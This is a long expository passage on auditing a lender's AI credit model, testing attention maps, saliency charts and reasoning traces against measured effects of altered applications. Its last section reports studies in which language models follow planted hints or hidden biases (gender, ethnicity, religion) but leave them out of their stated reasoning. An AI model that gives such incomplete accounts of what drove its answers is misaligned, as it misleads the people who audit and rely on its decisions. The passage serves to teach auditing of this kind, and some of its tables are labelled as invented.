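Interventions can also identify the cause of an attention pattern. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, proposed that the first token attracts attention because its internal representation differs statistically from those of other tokens. When they recreated that difference at other positions in the text, sinks appeared there too. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a word repeated many times attracts about as much attention as the first token. Both have unusually large internal representations, and switching off a small set of neurons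 shrank those representations.

These studies explain where attention goes, not why a model refuses a loan, but an auditor could still borrow their method. If a head in layer 20 gave "Ghana" a large weight, the auditor could replace that head's output with its average output over other files and rerun file 17. A large fall in the probability of refusal would be good evidence that nationality, or something else the head attended to, influenced the recommendation through that head. To find out which, the auditor could change the nationality line and run the file again.

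### A procedure for the lender's heat maps

The auditor should first ask how the lender obtained the attention weights. Suppliers that offer a model only through an interface generally do not provide them. If the lender uses such a model, the attention maps may have come from a different model.

The auditor should first ask which head, layer and output token the map shows, and why they were chosen. A good answer would be that removal tests on other files had shown that this head's weights predict influence. "It gave the clearest picture" is a bad answer, because the picture may seem clear only because it matches what a loan officer expects. The auditor should then compute the maps for all heads and count how many have nationality among their most heavily weighted words. If 38 out of 1,024 do, this doesn't prove that nationality influenced anything, but it contradicts the impression that the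 model hardly attended to it, and it gives the auditor 38 heads to test.

**2. Compare the learned weights with equal ones.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models for this, which is rarely practical with a large language model. The auditor can instead give equal weights to all the tokens the selected head can attend to, then rerun the files. Changing any one head out of 1,024 may make little difference, so the auditor should repeat the test on some randomly chosen heads for comparison. If the lender's map averages all the heads, this test won't work, because equal weights throughout the model would probably make its output useless.

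**3. Change highlighted words, pale words and random words.** *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which presents attention as an explanation of which laws apply to a case, checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights. For the lender, the pale words are at least as important, because its claim is about nationality. Invented results for file 17 might look like this:

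| Change to the application | Shading on the map | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% |
| Two missed payments changed to none | Dark | 61% |
| "Ghana" changed to "Austria" | Pale | 42% |
| Loan purpose changed from "car" to "motorcycle" | Pale | 83% |

The missed payments did influence the decision, as the map indicated, but nationality influenced it more. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, the trace will vary between runs, so the auditor has to run each version many times and compare how often each is refused.

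Replacing words is better than deleting them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation: its scores must predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. Deleting the nationality from a form may fail the second condition, and any change in the output could be caused by the gap itself. The auditor should also change every mention of the nationality at once. If the form says "Ghana" in one place and "Ghanaian passport" in another, changing only one may have no effect.

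**4. Repeated training.** The lender can't retrain a purchased language model, but if it adapted the model using its own loan files, it can repeat that step from several random starting points. If the resulting versions make similar recommendations but their maps differ widely, the maps are a poor description of the lender's system in general. Each map could still be accurate for its own version, so this test does not replace the third one.

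The results determine what the auditor can put in the report:

| Outcome | What the auditor may write |
|---|---|
| The lender cannot justify its choice of head | "The maps show selected attention weights. We did not rely on them as evidence of influence." |
| Equal weights in the selected head make no difference | "In the files tested, the recommendation did not depend on how this head distributed its attention." |
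| Highlighted words change the result more than random ones | "In the files tested, the highlighted words influenced the recommendation." |
| Pale words also change the result | "The maps omit inputs that influenced the recommendation." If nationality is one of them: "The results contradict the lender's claim." |
| Changing nationality has no effect in any file tested | "Changing the nationality line did not affect the recommendation in these files." The evidence for this is the test and not the pale shading. |
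| Maps differ widely between training runs | "The maps apply only to the model version that produced them." |

A financial supervisor without access to the model's parameters cannot recompute the maps or alter an attention head. It can still run the third test, which needs only the maps from the lender's folder and a way to send altered applications through the system.

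## Testing a saliency map

The folder for file 17 also contains a saliency map, a bar chart with a long bar for the missed payments and almost none for nationality. Researchers designed saliency methods to measure how much each input matters to the output, which should make their maps better evidence of influence than attention weights. But the length of a bar depends on settings that the chart doesn't show, and some popular methods produce nearly the same map for a trained model and one that has learned nothing.

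### How the bars get their length

The simplest saliency score is the gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for refusal, the gradient for input i is:

gradientᵢ = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the score rises when input i increases slightly and everything else stays the same. It can be near zero even for an important input. If the missed payments have already pushed the score close to its maximum, a slight change in them barely changes the score.

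*Integrated gradients* addresses this by comparing the application with a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a form full of zeros or a black image. The method moves in small steps from the baseline b to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores for all inputs add up to S(x) − S(b), the difference between the model's output for the application and for the baseline.

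Suppose a toy credit model multiplies the number of missed payments by the size of the loan in units of €5,000. The applicant in file 17 missed two payments and wants €15,000, so the inputs are (2, 3) and the risk score is 6. Three saliency maps of this one decision would be:

| Method | Missed payments | Loan size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
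| Integrated gradients, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |

The gradient is (3, 2) because one more missed payment would add 3 to the score and one more unit of loan would add 2. On the path from (0, 0), the gradients average 1.5 and 1, and multiplying them by the distances 2 and 3 gives 3 for each input. On the path from (2, 0), the number of missed payments never changes, so it gets no credit and the loan size gets all of it. The arithmetic is correct in all three maps, but a reader would conclude from the first that missed payments mattered most, from the second that both inputs mattered equally, and from the third that only the loan size mattered.

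A lender could hide a model's reliance on nationality by choosing the baseline. If the applicant is Ghanaian and the baseline is another form with "Ghana" in the nationality line, integrated gradients gives nationality a score of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. SHAP has a similar weakness. It starts from the model's average output for a comparison group and divides the difference between the applicant's result and that average among the inputs. If everyone in the comparison group is also Ghanaian, replacing the applicant's nationality with theirs changes nothing, so nationality again gets a score of zero.

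Grad-CAM, another common method, works on image models built from convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. It takes the pattern maps from the last such layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps only the positive values, producing a coarse heat map over the image. A lender might use it on a convolutional model that processes scanned forms, but not on a language model that reads text.

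Text is harder to score than numerical inputs because a word such as "Ghana" can't be increased slightly. The software has to score each of the numbers that represent the word and combine the scores into one bar. If it adds them, for example, positive and negative scores can cancel. The gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes to those numbers, and the changed numbers may not correspond to any word. The auditor wants to know what would happen if the form said "Austria" instead.

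*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper on evaluating explanations, lists other settings that researchers have found to affect saliency maps, including the random seed and the number of samples. Settings also affect the maps' test scores, so a submitter can pick a favorable test as well as a favorable map.

### Destroying the model to see if the map changes

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases two tests on this idea and applies them to image models, including Inception v3, which recognizes everyday objects, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing.

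"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" first tested the maps by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, from the layer nearest the output down to the input. It drew a new saliency map after each step, and Inception v3 took 17 steps. A separate version of the test randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

For the second test, they trained a new model on data with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. The model reached more than 95% accuracy on the training data by memorizing it, but did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

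| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered highlights |
| Integrated gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Signs changed almost at once, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the outline remained |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted the digit |

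Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Its maps stayed almost the same even when no learned weights were left. Its combination with Grad-CAM failed in the same way.

Everything a credit model learned from past loans is in its weights. If a map looks the same after someone replaces all the weights with random numbers, the map must come from the loan application and the layout of the network, so it cannot show what the model learned about missed payments or nationality. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after a model had trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to correct diagnoses.

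The researchers compared the failing methods to edge detectors, simple image filters that outline objects without using any model. The outlines often match what a person considers important, so a viewer can easily mistake them for an explanation. Integrated gradients has a related problem. It multiplies the gradient by the input, so a bird in the image remains recognizable in the product even if the gradient is random.

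The result also depends on whether the comparison keeps the sign of each score. Integrated gradients seemed to barely respond to randomization when the researchers ignored whether scores were positive or negative. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. An auditor should therefore ask for signed scores, which are also needed to tell whether an input pushed towards approval or refusal.

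The lender's maps explain decisions about text, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that text maps respond more strongly to randomization than image maps do. The researchers trained BERT, an early transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then randomized it layer by layer, with ten trials per layer. The median similarity between the new integrated gradients maps and the originals soon fell to near zero. Integrated gradients scores each of the many numbers that represent a word, then adds those scores together. They partly cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern survives. This is encouraging for a lender that uses integrated gradients, but the researchers illustrated the result with one sentence and checked it on ten.

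### Problems with the randomization test

A method can fail the test because the task is too easy. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond to it. The trained and untrained networks would then have similar maps, and both maps could be accurate.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this. In one task, a model received pairs of pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to name the object that belonged to the first of two groups. The untrained model's map highlighted both pictures, while the trained model's highlighted only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this test. Yona and Greenfeld still agreed that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, but they worried that the test may be too weak to separate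 good methods from bad ones.

An auditor could apply the same idea without retraining the model. The model can read file 17 again and answer a different question, such as what the applicant wants to buy. A map of that answer should highlight the loan purpose. If it highlighted the missed payments again, the maps would be better evidence of which parts of the form stand out than of the reasons for a refusal.

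A method can also score well just because its maps are noisy. Researchers usually measure how similar the maps are before and after randomization, and count low similarity as a good result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise do extremely well on this measure, because two random maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so the test tends to favor them.

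They also showed that randomizing a network from the top leaves more of it intact than one might expect. Features that the lower layers ignore remain irrelevant, and strong signals from those layers are likely to dominate even after passing through random weights. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. After the researchers randomized a layer in one such network, its scores for 1,000 object classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. Because the model stays partly the same in that case, a faithful map should too. Transformers also have skip connections, so an auditor should randomize the whole model and not just the top layers.

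Binder and colleagues then compared the randomization test with a test on the intact model, in which they blurred the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 images and recorded how much the prediction weakened. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than the ordinary gradient and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than both under randomization. They concluded that the randomization test can show whether a map responds to the model at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

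Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of each input before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. This suggests that noise accounted for some of the original differences, though most of the gap remained.

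The second version does not measure similarity. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole model is random:

change = (H(random model's map) − H(trained model's map)) / H(trained model's map)

H is the *entropy* of the scores, which is low if most of them fall in a narrow range and high if they are spread evenly over many values. If entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the change is 0.25. A method that always produces noise would have high entropy both times and a change near zero, so it could no longer pass just by being noisy.

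Passing even a perfect randomization test is at most a necessary condition for a useful map. Suppose a program computed a hash from the lender's model file and each word on the application, and used it as the length of that word's bar. Changing the weights would change every bar, so the method would pass, but the bars would contain no information about why the model refused anyone.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot establish

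The lender's claim depends on the short bar for nationality. In one study of clinical trials, researchers read SHAP scores the same way and concluded that eligibility criteria with scores near zero had no effect on the estimated benefit to patients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce a proof that such conclusions are not generally valid.

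The proof covers methods with two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share. They are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. They are also *linear*, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. The proof also makes two assumptions:

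- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes some values outside the small range that the auditor cares about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and in a different, fairly simple way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

A model with only one input, income, shows why the result holds. With one input, completeness fixes the score as the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the applicant earns €30,000 and the baseline is zero:

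| Model | Refusal probability at €0 | Refusal probability at €30,000 | Effect of small changes around €30,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | None | 0 |
| B | 10% | 60% | None | +50 points |
| C | 60% | 60% | Falls 3 points per extra €1,000 | 0 |

Models A and B treat this applicant identically, but their scores differ because they treat people with no income differently. Models A and C have the same score, although a small raise would help the applicant only under model C. So neither a score of zero nor a large score establishes whether income has an effect.

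The general result concerns any rule for deciding from the scores whether a feature matters. Its *sensitivity* is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and its *specificity* is the probability of clearing a feature that has no effect. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the rule might face. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule for reading SHAP charts guarantees a 90% chance of detecting an effect when a feature has one, it can guarantee at most a 10% chance of correctly finding no effect when the feature has none. An auditor could do equally well by guessing, since a coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, which also add up to 100%.

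This is a statement about guarantees, and a real credit model may behave much better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks per dataset and used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables of data. No method did much better than guessing on images.

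Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP full marks for faithfulness when they scored methods against Article 86 of the AI Act. That score is compatible with the theorem if faithfulness means that SHAP correctly divides up the difference from a comparison group. But the lender claims that the recommendation would have been the same with another nationality, and the theorem shows that even exact SHAP scores can't guarantee an answer to that kind of question.

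The result has limits that help an auditor. It does not apply to linear models, which simply add up weighted inputs, and most methods describe those correctly. The plain gradient is also reliable for extremely small changes. Above all, the theorem does not apply to someone who can run the model repeatedly. For one numerical feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting an effect with n randomly chosen changes as:

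1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the range of changes to the feature, and L is the limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. Testing ten features in combination takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, so this approach works best when the auditor has a specific suspicion.

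Nationality doesn't quite fit the theorem, since no country is a small step from Ghana in the way that €31,000 is from €30,000. But it is easy to test directly, because there are only about 200 countries and the auditor could try them all on file 17. The auditor would need more than one run per country only because the model's output varies.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Another way to test a map is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the model gets worse. But the model may get worse simply because it has never seen inputs with gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a uniform color cut their image model's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new model trained on images with the same proportion of random pixels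 replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar gaps and not from the loss of information.

They called their solution ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Calculate a saliency map for every image in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, in separate runs from 10% to 90% of the total.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
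4. Compare their accuracy with that of models trained after random removal. A good map should cause a steeper fall.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show what retraining adds. Only four of its 16 features were informative, and they ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing the top-ranked features quickly reduced accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

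On three large image collections, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse, even though the gradient had passed the randomization test. SmoothGrad did not help either. Two related methods did far better than chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much those maps vary.

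ROAR also has problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are, so a method's rank may partly reflect how its maps look.

The greater problem for an auditor is that ROAR evaluates a new model. Suppose the lender's model relies on the nationality line, and the form also asks for place of birth. If the auditor removed nationality and retrained, the new model could use place of birth instead and predict just as well. Nationality would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the model that refused the applicant in file 17 had used it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. The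 lender can't retrain its purchased model in any case, so the auditor should swap in realistic entries, as with the attention maps.

In medical imaging, evaluators may instead use a *localization* test, which checks whether the map covers an area that experts consider relevant, such as a tumor. This test measures whether a map is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the model. If a model relied on a hospital's watermark in the corner of the scan, an accurate map would highlight the watermark and fail the test.

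### How stable the bars are

If retyping the application or reordering two lines moved the longest bar from missed payments to income, the lender could hardly call either one the reason for the refusal. The largest recent test of this problem is *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the business software company Workday. They deleted each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. They treated the word whose deletion caused the largest fall as the explanation, then altered the text and checked whether the same word still caused the largest fall.

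They used six models, three collections of film reviews and news articles, and 200 texts from each. They altered every text in 18 ways, which gave 64,800 cases. The alterations included typing errors, deleted words, reordered words, synonyms and translation into German and back. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the top word changed:

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate where the model's answer stayed the same |
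|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The last four models generate text, as the lender's does, and their explanations were much more stable. The two older models are also far smaller, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of design. The last column shows that the flips were not just a result of the model changing its answer.

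How often the top word changed depended heavily on the type of alteration. Deleting words changed it in 83.4% of cases for the two older models and 19.8% for the four newer ones. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because the deletion may remove the top word itself. Alterations that keep the meaning changed the top word much less often, in only about 3% of cases for synonyms and 2% for back-translation.

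If the lender's model behaved like the largest one, about four of the 50 maps in the folder would have a different top word after an average alteration, and about one after a harmless rewording. But Zhang and colleagues tested short classification tasks, while the lender's model reads forms and may write a long reasoning trace before it answers. They also made their maps by deleting words, which is only one of many methods. In a smaller comparison using BERT, LIME was even less stable, with a flip rate of 74.4% against 58.9% for word deletion. The lender should therefore measure the stability of its own maps.

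A saliency map can be stable and still be wrong. An edge detector gives the same result every time, as would a program that always highlighted the first word on the form. An auditor needs a map that stays the same when someone rewords the application without altering its meaning, but changes when someone randomizes the model's weights.

### Testing the lender's bar charts

The lender first needs to disclose the method, the baseline or comparison group, the number of samples, the random seed, how the software combined the scores for each word, and whether it kept their signs. The auditor should then redraw the charts with other reasonable baselines, including some with a different nationality from the applicant's. If the nationality bar is short with one baseline and long with another, the lender cannot cite the short one as proof. If the lender won't disclose the baseline, the auditor should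 not rely on the chart.

The chart's meaning also depends on which output it explains. If the model wrote a reasoning trace before the word "refuse", the software may have held that trace fixed while it calculated the scores. The chart would then miss most of nationality's influence if nationality caused the refusal by shaping the trace and had almost no direct effect on the final word. If the software did hold the trace fixed, the auditor should ask for a chart that accounts for changes in the trace, or rely on complete reruns of the model.

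The next step is to randomize the model. This requires access to the parameters, so a supervisor may have to ask the lender or its supplier to run the test under observation. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for examining models of the Earth's atmosphere, provides a good template. It was tested by randomizing a model with five seeds and comparing the maps in four ways: trained model against random model, one random model against another, trained model against the input, and random model against the input. These comparisons help an auditor judge how much similarity to expect by chance or from the input alone.

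If the lender's charts hardly change when all the model's weights are randomized, the auditor should reject the method for every file, since it can't show what the model learned. If the charts change, the auditor may write only that they depend on the model. Methods that rerun the model on altered inputs will usually pass because a randomized model produces different outputs, so the test is most useful for gradient-based charts.

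The auditor then changes entries with long bars, entries with short bars and some chosen at random, as with the attention maps. A saliency map allows a stricter comparison because its bars have a size and a direction. With the same invented test results for file 17, where the probability of refusal was 84%, the comparison might be:

| Field | Length of bar | Change to the form | Measured fall in the probability of refusal |
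|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 25 points | Two changed to none | 23 points |
| Nationality | 2 points | "Ghana" to "Austria" | 42 points |
| Loan purpose | 1 point | "Car" to "motorcycle" | 1 point |

The bars are about right for two fields and badly wrong for nationality. They need not match the measurements exactly, because SHAP divides joint effects between fields and uses a different comparison. But a 40-point gap contradicts the lender's claim, even if its software calculated the chart correctly. If the bars predict the measured changes well in a random sample of files, the auditor can describe them as a reasonable guide to these changes in similar files. For the claim about nationality, the auditor should still cite the measured changes.

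Finally, the auditor rewords the applications without changing their meaning, for example by writing "loan for a car" instead of "car loan", changing the date format or moving two unrelated lines. The auditor then redraws each chart and, among files where the recommendation stays the same, counts how often the longest bar moves to another field and how often nationality enters the top five. The auditor also repeats some charts without rewording to measure how much of the movement comes from random sampling.

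If the charts change often under harmless rewording, a single chart can't support a statement about the main reason for a refusal, and the lender should not copy such reasons into letters to applicants. If the charts remain stable, the auditor may write that harmless rewording did not affect them. Stability does not make up for failing the comparison with measured changes, because a chart that leaves out nationality every time is also stable.

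## Testing whether a reasoning trace names what influenced the answer

The reasoning trace for file 17 is a page of text, with no shading or bars to compare with measurements. It gives the two missed payments as the reason for refusal and, like the other 49 traces in the lender's folder, does not mention nationality. The more often models leave out things that changed their answers, the weaker this omission is as evidence that nationality played no part. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly by planting an influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

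### Planting a cue

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the standard experiment on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Read the trace in each of these cases and decide whether it acknowledges the hint as a factor in the answer.

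acknowledgment rate = traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the traces mention it, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 30 traces give reasons for an answer the model would not have given without the hint. Cases where the answer stayed the same don't count, because the hint had no effect to report.

A model may also switch to the hinted answer for a reason other than the hint. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and only hints that point to wrong answers. Its questions are open-ended, because with four options a model can pick the hinted one by chance. Young's questions had four options, but the models ran on a setting that removes most of the randomness in their answers.

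### Results since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team arranged the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks, and the traces never mentioned the pattern.

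Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use their traces at all in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model answer immediately from what remained. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the model had probably settled on its conclusion before writing the rest. The trace's effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning can be accurate or inaccurate whether the model writes it before or after reaching its conclusion.

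In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put a mistake into one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a small model, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The types of mistake differed between the mathematics and the other tasks, but in a matched comparison difficulty mattered far more than the type of mistake. On easy tasks the model mostly ignored what it had written. An auditor could change "two missed payments" to "no missed payments" in the trace for file 17 and let the model continue. If it still recommended refusal, that sentence did not produce the result, though the model might have gone back to the payment history on the form.

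In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the planted-cue test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so an auditor should not assume that a detailed trace is complete. Other researchers got different figures for DeepSeek-R1. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which it mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning. In a third study, by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

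Young's 2026 experiment was much larger, with 41,832 runs and 10,276 changed answers. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where the answer changed, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied almost as much by type of hint as by model. It was 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer key obtained without authorization.

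Model size explained very little of the variation in rates. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%, so a lender can't cite its model's size as evidence that the reasoning traces name what influenced the answers.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The first reason matters for the lender because nationality is one ordinary entry among many on a form, which makes it easier to leave unmentioned than a note about a stolen answer key. Acknowledgment rates for nationality could well be lower than those Young found.

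### Final answers and tool results

Most reasoning models write a trace and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

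For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the trace but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases. A word search misses paraphrases, and it can count words on Young's list, such as "source" and "evaluation", when they don't refer to the hint. But these errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points. If the lender submitted the short justification printed under each recommendation as the model's reasoning, the auditor could miss most of the mentions in the full trace.

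In these experiments the hint was part of the question. A system that looks things up may also be influenced by the results of a database query or search. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, the user asked about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received information about the user's political views. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

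The researchers counted how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than counting mentions of the information. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the difference narrowed because the models left more decisions unstated when the information came from user messages. The study counted answers that matched the user's preference, some of which may have matched by coincidence.

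The lender's model can read an applicant's nationality on the form, but it may also get it from a credit bureau query or infer it from regular transfers to relatives in Accra. The percentages for users' political views don't apply to applicants' citizenship, which is a different kind of influence. The auditor should still test each route separately, since traces that mention the nationality line might not mention the bank statement.

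### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. Their test addresses an objection a lender might raise, that its application form contains no such hints. They gave 15 frontier models pairs of mirrored questions, for example whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. They removed ambiguous pairs, so answering yes to both questions, or no to both, was always a contradiction.

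Models did contradict themselves in this way, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The researchers think that the wording of the question biased the model towards yes or no, and that the model then wrote an argument for that answer. The model might instead have recalled different facts each time, though the researchers give several reasons to doubt this. They had not traced the cause inside the models.

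Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, come much closer to the lender's case. They had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model looked at a few of the applications and proposed characteristics that might matter. For each one, software produced two versions of an application that differed only in that characteristic. The researchers reported an influence as unmentioned if it met two conditions:

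- Approvals shifted in one direction by more than chance could explain, after a correction for the number of characteristics tested.
- Among the pairs with different decisions, no more than 30% of the responses cited the characteristic as a reason.

The table gives the change in the approval rate, in percentage points, for the unmentioned influences they found:

| Model | Unmentioned influences on loan approval |
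|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Female applicant +2.1; proficient English +3.5; formal tone +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English +4.8; formal tone +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant +2.8; proficient English +2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Female applicant +1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Female applicant +2.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Female applicant +2.2; minority-sounding name +2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity +6.0; majority religion −3.7 |

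In one pair, the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither trace gave religion as a reason, and an auditor who read only the rejection would have seen a sensible argument about debt.

The shifts are small, and some could be side effects of the rewriting, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed characteristics to avoid this. To check the method, they instructed a model to apply known biases. The method found 85% of the biases that the model kept out of its trace, and it never reported a bias as unmentioned when the trace stated it.

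The reported influences don't include nationality. That could mean it had no effect, that the models cited it too often for it to qualify, or that the software never proposed it. So the lender can't use this result to clear its own model.

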